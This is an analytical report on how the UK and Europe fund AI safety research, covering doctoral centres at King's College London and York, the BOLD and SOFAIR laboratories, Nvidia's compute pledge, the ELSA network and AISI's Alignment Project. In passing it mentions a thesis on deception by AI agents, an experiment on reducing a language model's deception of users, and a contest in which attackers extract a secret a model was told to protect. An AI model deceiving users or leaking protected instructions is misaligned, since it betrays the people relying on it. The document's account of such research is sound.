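The UK pays for many of its doctoral students through centres for doctoral training. A centre admits a group of students each year and trains them together, whereas a conventional British doctoral student works mainly with one supervisor. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding agency, covers the full cost of the AI centres it chose in its latest competition. Each centre is to train five yearly cohorts, and each student takes four years.

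One of the earlier centres, in Safe and Trusted AI, belongs to King's College London and Imperial College London. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) announced it in February, with a plan for five cohorts and around 65 students. The founders considered a system safe if someone can give assurance about its behaviour, and trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions.

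The centre specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit statements that people can read and check. A symbolic planner for a warehouse robot might contain the rule that the robot never enters an aisle while a person is in it, and a verification program could check every plan against that rule. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can check them in the same way.

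Students register at whichever of the two universities employs their main supervisor, and can use the resources of both. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* combines an individual research project with courses on technical methods, ethics and responsible research. Students also do a group project and a hackathon with the centre's industrial partners and attend a yearly retreat, and they can take internships. Companies and other partners have committed more than £1 million, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*.

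Recruitment went roughly to plan. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022) reports 14 students in that cohort, and its *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports 20 in the next. The centre later supported more than 60 students, but graduates took much longer to appear.

| Date | Stage | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
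| February 2019 | Funding announced | – |
| September 2019 | Planned start of the first cohort | 7 months |
| October 2023 | Fifth and last cohort starts | 4 years 8 months |
| December 2023 | Centre announces its first graduate | 4 years 10 months |
| October 2027 | Fifth cohort completes four years | 8 years 8 months |

If each graduate then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher before getting a post that let them take students, the centre's first new supervisor would start around the end of 2026 and those from the last cohort around 2030. In the meantime, each student takes up supervisors' time.

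STAI CDT's *Theses* lists ten people who passed their final examination between 2023 and 2025. It omits at least two others, Mackenzie Jorgensen and Avinash Kori, whom the centre congratulated in its news. The first three cohorts probably had about 30 students in total, since the last two account for 34 of the planned 65. Twelve known graduates would be a slow rate of completion, but the list is incomplete, the third cohort reached its fourth anniversary only in autumn 2025, and the pandemic kept the centre online for two years.

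### What the graduates studied and where they went

The 12 theses show how much a count of new safety researchers depends on the definition. Francis Rhys Ward's thesis is about deception by AI agents and would easily meet the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which is limited to misaligned systems. Nandi Schoots's thesis, *Untangling Neural Networks*, may also meet it. Patrick Henriksen worked on robustness, developing ways to prove mathematically that a neural network will withstand disturbances such as poor lighting or a failing sensor. Others wrote about social media algorithms, robots' explanations of their behaviour, and visual reasoning. Most of these subjects would fit the wider agenda of ELSA, the European network. The centre has therefore produced one or two AI safety researchers by the institute's definition, and nearly a dozen by ELSA's.

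Jorgensen's research, for example, would count only under the wider definition. She studied systems that classify people, for instance as good or bad credit risks, and methods meant to make them fairer. In experiments, she found that common methods can, under certain conditions, prolong or worsen harm to historically disadvantaged groups. This harm is serious, but the systems she studied cause it without deceiving anyone or escaping human control.

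The centre's research has also changed since its founders chose symbolic AI in 2019. STAI CDT reports that Shahin Honarvar tests how reliably large language models write code and that Shuyin Ouyang has studied why ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request. Students can evidently follow a changing field even when their centre was named and funded before the change. Some also add short programmes to their doctorates, as Israel Mason-Williams did with a fellowship in European AI policy.

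The centre has reported the next jobs of a few of its students. Henriksen joined Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of Imperial and works on robustness (STAI CDT, 2023). Jorgensen went to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, to work on human oversight as part of ELSA (STAI CDT, 2025). *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (STAI CDT, 2025) describes Willis's post on a project about how groups of AI agents cooperate. The AI Security Institute funds the project, and Yali Du, one of the centre's supervisors, leads it.

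All three stayed close to the subject of their training, one in a company and two in research institutions. But the centre chose them for interviews, just as MATS chooses the alumni in its advertising, so their cases are evidence that some graduates get such jobs, but not of how many do.

### The failed bid for renewal

King's sought a second round of funding. In April 2023 UKRI (2023) invited full bids for 32 proposals, including one from King's for a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), led by Elizabeth Black, the existing centre's director. UKRI then awarded £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities. King's was not among the winners UKRI named on the eve of the first international AI Safety Summit.

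The University of York did win, with a centre called SAINTS that plans to train 60 researchers. The university's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it the UK's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to AI safety. York approaches the subject through safety engineering, using methods that engineers developed for other safety-critical machines. One question in its proposal was how a hospital can be sure that a cancer-screening system remains safe as the system is updated and staff come to rely on it. Such research has little in common with most projects by MATS fellows.

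The UK therefore kept a doctoral centre for AI safety but funded it at a different university, with a different research tradition. The 12 awards average £9.75 million. If York received that amount, the public cost would be about £162,500 per student. Its first students were due to start in 2024–25, so the first should finish their doctorates around 2028 and the last around 2032. UKRI therefore had to judge in 2023 what kind of safety researcher the country would need as late as 2032.

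King's College London has continued the work by running STaR-AI as one of its own prize doctoral programmes, with supervisors from informatics, digital humanities and law. The older centre has also accepted what it calls aligned students, who join its training but are funded from elsewhere. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* (2025) advertised one such place, on how members of the public might audit AI systems that write articles. That is a small intake compared with the earlier cohort of 20. Even so, King's academics kept their posts and could go on supervising, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute lost its staff when Oxford let their contracts end.

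### Fellowships for individual academics

Funders can also support individual researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 grant programme, pays for PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in what it calls AI existential safety, meaning research on how AI might cause a global catastrophe and how to prevent one. This subject is much narrower than the ones the doctoral centres cover. An individual award can be this narrow because the funder does not need a whole department to agree on the subject. However, the fellow must still find a university with a suitable supervisor.

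The UK's Turing AI Fellowships are larger and mostly serve another purpose. On 16 November 2026, UKRI (2026) announced 20 new fellows, with more than £39 million in funding, or nearly £2 million each. Seventeen hold interdisciplinary awards, for experts in other subjects who want to use AI in their research. The other three hold global awards, meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK.

None of the first six fellows in the announcement works mainly on AI safety. Their subjects are neutrino detectors, conditions underground and beneath the seabed, historical wills, protein design, large-scale health data and dark matter. The dark matter project comes closest, because Jocelyn Monroe of Oxford will use the search to develop more trustworthy AI for identifying extremely rare events. Thiago Sogo Bezerra's neutrino research may make nuclear reactors safer, but that is not AI safety. Six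 fellows are too few to show how many of all 20 work on AI safety, but a high number is unlikely because 17 of the awards are for applying AI to other disciplines. Counting the whole £39 million as spending on AI safety would therefore be a large overestimate.

### How the UK funds BOLD and SOFAIR

A laboratory brings professors, postdoctoral researchers, students and equipment together under one budget. In June 2026, the UK government chose two new university laboratories for fundamental AI research. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with University College London (UCL) and Imperial. UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh.

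The UK government promised two new AI laboratories up to £60 million over six years, plus computing worth tens of millions of pounds (*UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, 2026). It had originally planned one laboratory with £40 million. Each of the two can now expect at most £30 million, a quarter less.

According to UKRI, each laboratory gets about £8 million at first, and the remaining £44 million depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. This protects the funder from paying for six years of poor work. Because the assessment comes only months after the launch, the assessors can judge plans and recruitment but will see few research results. UKRI has reserved £2 million per laboratory for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student.

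BOLD began by recruiting up to 12 fellows. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers that also runs a doctoral programme, advertised the posts for the laboratory in *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026). Fellows choose their own research questions and earn up to £84,663 a year. Twelve fellows at the top salary would cost about £1 million a year before pensions and other employment costs, a fifth of the £5 million a year BOLD will have if it gets its full award. The posts last only 12 months, although the laboratory is looking into extensions. A year is long enough for an experienced researcher to complete a project, but not to supervise a doctorate from start to finish.

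Neither laboratory exists mainly for safety research. BOLD's three themes are new learning algorithms, human-centred AI and AI in physical machines such as robots. The University of Oxford says it will develop systems that can "operate safely and effectively in the real world". In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba describes Imperial's share as work on robotics, engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery. Research on preventing robots from injuring people would make them safer and could count as robustness research, but most of the programme aims to make AI learn better and more efficiently.

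SOFAIR aims to design new kinds of open-source AI that run on widely available hardware. According to the University of Oxford, the laboratory hopes to address current systems' weaknesses, including those in robust reasoning, awareness of uncertainty and explainability. All three matter for safety. For example, a system that recognises its own uncertainty can ask for help before it makes a dangerous mistake. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh also hope for more reliable and transparent systems.

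Some of this research could also make safety harder to achieve, because developers can't easily correct or withdraw a capable system that anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer. Whether SOFAIR reduces or increases risk overall will depend on what it builds. The government and UKRI set aside money for doctoral students but none specifically for safety, so no one can give a reliable figure for the safety share of the £60 million. It is more accurate to treat all of it as general AI research that may have some benefits for safety than to add it to a total for AI safety funding.

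### Computing time

University researchers need computing power. BOLD has 3 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The GPUs are part of Isambard, a computing cluster in Bristol that researchers at many institutions share. The allocation equals about 340 GPUs running continuously for a year. BOLD hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia GPU, which could supply 3 million hours in less than a month.

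Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a change in training makes a language model less likely to deceive its users. One training run uses eight GPUs for three days, or 576 GPU-hours. She tries four versions of the change and runs each five times, because a single run may give an unusual result by chance. The 20 runs need 11,520 GPU-hours. BOLD's allocation would cover 260 such experiments. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, each experiment would cost $28,800, most of the computing budget of a MATS fellow on the highest allowance.

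Researchers who run a model on their own cluster can study and alter its inner workings, while someone who uses it through a company's website can usually only send it questions and read the answers. But researchers can run only models that their laboratory has trained or whose weights the developer has released. To study the inner workings of a company's other models, they need the company's permission, however many GPUs they have.

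In mid-October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, promised British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years. Researchers will get the time through British cloud companies that work with Nvidia, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* in Imperial's student newspaper (Carrillo, 2026). Recipients include BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial. The time is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, in The News, also lists the security of large general-purpose models and the safety of robots as priorities.

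At $2.50 an hour, $50 million would buy 20 million GPU-hours a year, nearly seven times BOLD's initial allocation on Isambard. The real amount depends on the price Nvidia and its partners put on the time. If they use list prices, the gift will cost them less than $250 million. Researchers cannot spend the gift on salaries, and BOLD and SOFAIR will together have at most £10 million a year in government cash, averaged over six years, so they may have too few people to use all the computing time.

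Unlike the government's £60 million, the pledge is tied to safety, and it could persuade researchers at both laboratories to take up safety questions. It also gives them a reason to relabel planned work as safety research, a problem Open Philanthropy noticed among applicants after 2015. Imperial has not yet said which projects or departments will benefit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge is changing what researchers study. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since academics who build their methods on its chips are likely to keep using them. Nvidia and its competitor AMD were both BOLD collaborators before the pledge, as the University of Oxford reported after the laboratory's launch festival.

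### Movement between universities and companies

Companies can offer researchers higher pay and more computing power than most universities, and they recruit both new PhD graduates and established professors. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations* gives figures for a doctoral centre in biomedical AI that recruited from 2019 to 2023, the same years as the centre at King's. In autumn 2025, 42% of its graduates worked in industry, 42% in universities, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. Biomedical researchers have employers, such as drug companies, that safety researchers lack, so the proportions may differ for AI safety.

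If York's 60 students followed the same pattern, about 25 would work in industry and 25 in universities. Many of those in universities would hold temporary postdoctoral posts, and only some would ever supervise doctoral students. Universities still attract some of the most sought-after graduates. BAIR (2026), the AI research laboratory at Berkeley, reported that members of its latest doctoral class were going on to faculty and postdoctoral positions. Their research subjects included AI safety.

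A researcher who leaves a university for a company's safety team stays in the field and may get access to models that no academic can examine, but the university loses a supervisor. A professor who takes on one doctoral student a year for 20 years trains 20 researchers, while one who leaves after five years trains only five. Company researchers can make up part of the difference by mentoring fellows at programmes such as MATS, but they cannot normally award doctorates or teach undergraduates.

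BOLD is trying to reverse the flow of researchers to AI companies. Its advertisement seeks people who finished a doctorate a couple of years ago and now work at a leading AI company, as well as academics who already run a group and doubt that their present arrangement lets them make a difference. It offers them freedom, computing and colleagues. The short contract weakens the offer, because a company researcher would have to give up a secure job for a post that might end after a year. BOLD also welcomes researchers on sabbatical, who can go back to their old jobs afterwards.

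A joint appointment reduces the same risk by letting someone work for a university and a company at once. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for about ten years. The university keeps a teacher it might otherwise lose, and students may gain contacts and access to better equipment. However, a professor with two employers has less time for students, and the company may restrict what they publish. A professor who does safety research on systems made by their second employer also has a conflict of interest.

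## European research networks and the case of ELSA

A network of excellence, unlike a university laboratory, funds researchers to work together while they stay in their own universities, institutes and companies. It can start quickly and draw on supervisors who are already employed, but it creates few new posts.

The European Union introduced networks of excellence in its 2002–06 research programme because officials thought European research was too fragmented and wanted to integrate separate groups permanently. According to the European Court of Auditors' *‘Networks of Excellence’ and ‘Integrated Projects’ in Community research policy* (2009), the EU contributed €1.2 billion to 167 networks, which averaged about 30 partners each. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, belongs to a newer group. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August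 2026*, called it one of only nine networks of excellence that the EU funds in AI and related technologies. Canada also funds AI safety research through what it calls Solution Networks.

### How a network links its members

The members first agree on a research agenda, so that each group knows what the others are working on. Many of the networks of 2002–06 also exchanged staff, held summer schools, and used part of their grants to fund small projects through internal calls for proposals.

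ELSA's Mobility Fund paid for research visits by doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and senior staff. ELSA also gave small companies €60,000 each to work with its researchers on practical applications. In the first call, 81 companies applied and six were selected, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers ELSA's first 18 months and is published on CORDIS, the EU's research database. By June 2025, ELSA had funded twelve companies.

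A shared benchmark is a test with the same data and scoring rules for everyone. Without one, two groups that claim to protect patients' records may each report success on a test of their own design. ELSA's research agenda covers two ways to test such claims. One uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system reveals. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results S:

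Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding a patient's record makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. If ε is 2, it can make a result more than seven times as likely. Researchers can also measure privacy by attacking the system and seeing how much private information comes out. The formula covers every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet, but it may overstate the danger from attacks people can carry out today.

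### ELSA's members and research

ELSA began on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members in eight countries. CISPA, a German research centre for information security in Saarbrücken, coordinated it under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. The other founders included Oxford, ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Society, Nvidia and several smaller companies. In *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022), ELLIS announced about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the UK and Switzerland for an initial three years.

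CORDIS lists seven of the 26 participants, all with British or Swiss addresses, separately from the EU participants. If these seven shared the €2.5 million, they received an average of about €357,000 each, compared with about €395,000 for each of the other 19. The British and Swiss governments therefore seem to have funded their own researchers at nearly the same rate as the EU funded the others.

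The members worked in three research programmes. Researchers in the technical robustness and safety programme tested how AI systems respond to attacks, estimated how uncertain the systems' predictions are, and developed certificates, which are proofs that no disturbance up to a stated size can change a system's answer. The privacy programme developed ways to train a model on data from several organisations without exposing individual records. Its researchers later added work on synthetic data, which imitates real records so that others can study it with less risk to the people in those records.

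Lancaster University led the third programme, on human agency and oversight, in which computer scientists worked with legal researchers. The university's *ELSA* describes systems that explain their decisions using prototypes, or typical examples. Such a system might show a doctor the earlier scans that a new scan most resembles. The approach is meant to combine the flexibility of neural networks with some of the transparency of symbolic AI, the speciality of the doctoral centre at King's College London.

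In June 2025 the European Commission extended ELSA by a year, to 31 August 2026. The network also began to admit new members, and *15 research institutions and universities join “ELSA* (Engel, 2025) named fifteen that September. They added six countries to the network: Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine. When CISPA announced them, the grant had only eleven months left. ELLIS Freiburg, one of the fifteen, gives a total of 47 partners, so a few more may have joined later.

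### ELLIS and its doctoral programme

ELSA built on an existing network, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), which researchers had founded in 2018. ELLIS already connected more than 100 organisations when ELSA applied for its grant. ELSA copied ELLIS's structure of research programmes, local units and training for young researchers, and relied on the ELLIS doctoral programme to recruit students.

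ELLIS PhD students have two supervisors. According to ELLIS Freiburg, they spend at least half their time with the main supervisor and at least six months with the second, in one visit or several. ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process* requires the time with the second supervisor to be in a different country or an industrial laboratory. For instance, a student working on privacy in Helsinki could spend six months in Saarbrücken learning how security researchers attack the kind of system she is trying to protect.

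ELLIS provides no funding apart from small travel grants, so the main supervisor's university or another funder must pay for the doctorate. Students who have already started a doctorate with an ELLIS supervisor can also apply within their first six months. Some ELLIS students would therefore have done a doctorate with the same supervisor anyway. For them, the programme adds a second supervisor, a period elsewhere and a wider circle of colleagues.

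For the 2025–26 round, ELLIS received 2,111 complete applications and admitted 121 students. This 5.7% admission rate is almost the same as the offer rate in the anonymous figures for MATS's summer 2026 fellowship. But 231 supervisors had signed up, nearly two for every student admitted, so a lack of willing supervisors can't have been the only limit on the intake, at least in machine learning as a whole. Many may have lacked the money for a student or found no suitable candidate.

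The programme has grown considerably. In 2022, before ELSA began, ELLIS admitted just over 50 students, who joined 130 already enrolled. ELSA may have attracted some of the later applicants, but interest in AI was rising everywhere over the same period, and ELSA was only one of several networks connected with ELLIS.

### What €10 million could pay for

An equal split of €10 million among 26 members over four years would give each about €96,000 a year. EU research grants normally add 25% to direct costs for overheads, so about €77,000 of this would be left for pay, travel and equipment, roughly the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. The real shares were probably unequal, and €720,000 of the total went to the twelve companies. Even so, Lancaster's ELSA team is about the size this estimate suggests, with one professor, one senior research associate and one administrator.

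The average would have been €128,000 a year if ELSA had ended after three years as planned. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists an EU budget of €7,434,058.75 for all four years, almost the same as the amount announced for three, so the extension apparently gave members another year to spend the existing EU money.

A single institution can do more with €10 million. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre about $1.1 million a year, roughly ten times the average ELSA member's share. York's doctoral centre has an estimated public cost of £162,500 per student, so €10 million would train about 50 doctoral students there. The EU spread the money over 26 institutions, so each received enough to take part in a common programme but not enough to establish a research group.

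The argument for spending ELSA's budget on visits, contacts and shared tools instead of new posts depends on how much more productive they make researchers whom other funders already pay. The size of this effect is unknown, but suppose that each of the 26 members employs ten people who work on ELSA's subjects, or 260 in total. A 10% increase in their productivity would equal the work of 26 researchers, about as many as the whole budget could employ. A 1% increase would equal the work of fewer than three, and new posts would have been a better use of the money.

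New members increase the possible gain from a network but also make it harder to coordinate. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. ELSA's 26 founders could form 325 pairs, and the fifteen later members raised the number to 820. Most of these pairs will never work together, and a budget for one researcher per member could not support that many collaborations.

### What ELSA produced

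In *ELSA*, a set of slides from April 2026, Angelov, the head of the oversight programme, listed the network's main results, including more than 200 open-access papers, 80% of them at leading conferences and journals, and more than 60 pieces of software. The paper count is probably out of date, since Engel had already reported over 220 in June 2025.

Those 220 papers amount to about three a year for each founding member, which is a lot for a grant that paid for about one researcher per member. The count covers papers that acknowledge ELSA, and many of their authors probably had other funding. Members had published more than 120 papers by February 2024, 18 months after the start. Papers often take a year or more to produce, so some of this research probably began before the grant. The papers are good evidence that ELSA's members were active and competent, but not that the network led to the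 research.

Joint papers are somewhat better evidence of a network's effect. Angelov lists a 2024 paper with 21 authors on a capture-the-flag contest for language models, in which attackers try to obtain a secret that defenders have told the model to protect. Such a contest needs many teams, which a network can help assemble. To measure the effect properly, an evaluator could count the pairs of members who first published together after 2022 and compare that count with the count for similar European groups outside ELSA.

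The figures for doctoral applications are harder to interpret. One of Angelov's slides lists more than 300 applications on ELSA's subjects. Another lists 1,500 applicants to ELLIS, over a third of them on those subjects, which would be more than 500. The larger figure seems to come from the 2024–25 round, because the same slide also lists the roughly 3,200 registrations that ELLIS (2025) reported for that round. The smaller figure may come from an earlier year.

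ELLIS typically accepts 5% to 10% of eligible applicants, so the 500 applications would lead to about 25 to 50 doctoral places. These students will need several years to graduate, and ELSA's subjects also include privacy and other topics that many funders would not call AI safety. The applications show that young researchers want to study the subject with European supervisors, but they are a poor measure of how many trained researchers the network has added.

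ELSA's benchmark platform has been running since June 2023, with data and measures for all six of the network's application areas. Groups outside the network can use it, so it could be valuable beyond ELSA's members. Angelov calls it internationally successful but gives no user numbers. In guidance for the earlier networks, the European Commission warned that setting up common tools does not by itself demonstrate lasting integration, and advised networks to measure whether their members used the tools more over time (reported in CORDIS's *Commission publishes performance indicators for Networks of Excellence*).

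ELSA's researchers also advised the EU on its AI Act. They contributed a study of technical ways to meet the act's transparency rules and took part in a panel on loss of control at a workshop of the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the act. Officials could find this expertise more easily because a network had brought the researchers together.

### Whether earlier networks outlasted their grants

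The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the networks of 2002–06 and found that they promoted collaboration well. All the coordinators who answered its survey were satisfied with the networking, as were 94% of the other participants. But none of the networks it audited could continue without public money. Independent experts judged that 59 of a wider set of 101 networks had fully integrated their members' activities.

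Participants in one network told the auditors that they could not continue its joint activities if the funding stopped. That network had created a web portal and a school in its subject, and already obtained a second EU grant.

The auditors found several reasons for the lack of lasting integration. Most participants committed only a small part of their research capacity, and few of the leading scientists the networks had hoped to involve took an active part. Member institutions had often been competitors, and they refused to let the network's governing bodies decide how to use their resources. The five-year limit on a network's duration was also too short. ELSA had four years, and many of its members received too little central funding to support one researcher, so it probably faced some of the same difficulties.

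The Commission disagreed with part of this verdict, replying that several networks had achieved self-sustained integration, according to CORDIS. Both claims can be true, because the auditors visited only eight of the 167 networks. If those eight were a random sample, finding no successes among them would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 31% across all 167 (1 − 0.05^(1/8), at 95% confidence). A 2008 study for the Commission also concluded that only a minority of networks had moved convincingly towards supporting themselves.

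Most of the networks still seem to have needed public money. According to CORDIS's *NoEs call for additional EU support to guarantee permanence*, 56 of them, representing more than 13,000 researchers, asked the Commission to secure the future of the most successful ones. They had an interest in asking, but would have had less reason to if they could pay for themselves. The EU later opened a call, listed on CORDIS as *Strengthening the implementation of durable integration in FP6 Networks of Excellence*.

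The auditors' test was demanding because the earlier networks were supposed to integrate their members permanently. ELSA received an ordinary EU research grant and could succeed without merging its members, as long as they kept working together. It also had an advantage over many earlier networks, because ELLIS existed before the grant and has continued after it.

### What followed the grant

ELSA held its last general assembly in Saarbrücken in May 2026, as ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly* had announced, and its grant ended on 31 August. No single project seems to have replaced it. In April, Angelov listed one related EU project that was already funded, ELLIOT, which develops large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data. ELLE, a proposal to an EU scheme for training researchers, was in negotiation. Another EU proposal was under review, and members were preparing a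 bid to the German research ministry.

Other organisations have continued the training. ELLIS has opened another doctoral round and expects about 200 supervisors to take part. CISPA held the final of a European hackathon series in July 2026, after regional contests in six cities. The series involved 300 early-career researchers. Tasks in the final included detecting hidden marks in AI-generated text and reconstructing private data from collaborative learning, both close to ELSA's research.

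It is less clear who will maintain the benchmark platform. No final report on the grant seems to be public yet, though one could show how much each member received and whether use of the platform grew. Until one is published, most of the evidence on ELSA's last two and a half years comes from its own members.

The personal links formed through ELSA look more likely to last than the attention to safety. ELIAS, a sister network, will hold a winter school with ELLIS in January 2027 for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and established members. It will cover robotics, sustainability and models that combine several kinds of data. Researchers who met through ELSA can keep working together there, but their next grants may be for something other than safety.

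## Open grant calls in the United Kingdom and the United States

ELSA's grant went to institutions that had already formed a consortium. An open call can also reach researchers the funder doesn't know of, including people who have never worked on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute ran an open call in 2015. The UK government has since run several, the largest with money from other governments, companies and charities.

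### What a call consists of

Outsiders can see from a call's list of subjects where the funder thinks they could help. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked two questions about misaligned AI that were broad enough to leave room for many disciplines. The organisers hoped for ideas from fields ranging from cognitive science to information theory, and invited specialists as well as people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject.

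Under the eligibility rules, a university in any country could apply if its own national research agency would fund it. Registered non-profits could also apply, and companies could apply on additional terms. An economist at Yale therefore had the same access as one in London, but a researcher without an institution would have had to find one.

Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private funders for companies that sell alignment products.

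The call opened on 30 July 2025, and applicants had six weeks to submit a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest. AISI planned to assess these within a week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write and refine a full proposal with help from a research sponsor, so a mathematician with a promising technique could get advice from someone who knew the field before the final decision.

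The two stages also save applicants' time. Suppose an expression of interest takes two working days and a full proposal takes 20. If all 800 applicants wrote full proposals, they would spend 16,000 working days. If all 800 wrote expressions of interest and 101 went on to write full proposals, as happened in the Alignment Project, they would spend 3,620 working days.

Funders also require reports. AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it normally pays monthly in arrears, once recipients have reported on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but recipients must pay salaries before the grant arrives, which a small non-profit may find much harder than a large university would.

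### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what funders must offer scientists to change subject. It studies the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to projects on topics that scientists choose themselves. The NIH also holds one-time competitions on narrower subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and usually sets aside $2–3 million for each.

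Myers looked at which scientists entered these competitions. He knew how much money each competition offered and how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched its subject, and he allowed for the number of rivals a scientist could expect. If scientists enter competitions far from their own work only when a lot of money is on offer, their choices show how much they want in return for changing subject.

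He measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, a and b:

Sim(a, b) = Σ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ)

The sum covers every topic j. The term λⱼ,ₓ depends on how often the topic appears in document x, and fⱼ is how common the topic is across the literature. Rare topics therefore count for more. If one topic accounts for 1% of the literature and another for 0.01%, sharing the rarer one adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal.

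Myers found that scientists needed a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change. A scientist with a 10% chance of winning $1 million, for example, would need a 40% chance of winning the same amount, or a 10% chance of winning $4 million, to choose the less familiar project. An abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

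Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates the size of the change with the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would test a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. Most people would say both projects belong to the same field, and either is much closer to the scientist's previous work than AI safety is to most economists' work.

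Scientists expect more money for larger changes to their research. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that they would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Closeness also affected scientists' decisions to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

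Myers also asked whether the winners did the research the NIH had paid for. NIH applicants are reviewed by scientific subject but compete for the budget of a particular institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, so two equally good proposals can have different chances if one institute has less money that year. Myers used these differences to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years.

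Persuading researchers to change subject may take less money in AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 per item, whereas an economist or mathematician needs mostly time and perhaps some computing. The NIH also tends to hold targeted competitions on subjects that scientists have neglected, while interest in AI is high. And a call can succeed without persuading the average scientist if it finds the few whose existing skills suit the new subject.

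Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the additional cost of such grants.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project began with over £15 million. Its partners included the American philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and British research funders, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, and the total had risen to £27 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said that its money would not affect which projects were selected.

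The scheme had become large by the standards of the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At the exchange rate Transformer used, the scheme's £27 million is $36 million, three times as much. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

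The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101, or about 13%. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and AISI funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Canada paid for four Canadian projects within the scheme.

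If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The real average may be lower. In February 2026 the government described the money as "available", and AISI called it awarded only later. The total may also include computing credits, which researchers cannot spend on salaries.

The average grant of £450,000 (about $600,000) is 15% of Myers's estimate for a 30% change of direction. The expected funding per application is only about £34,000 (7.5% of £450,000), yet more than 800 teams applied. Either changing direction costs much less in these fields than in biomedicine, or many applicants proposed work close to what they were already doing. The projects AISI has described suggest that both are partly true.

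### An economics project and a physics project

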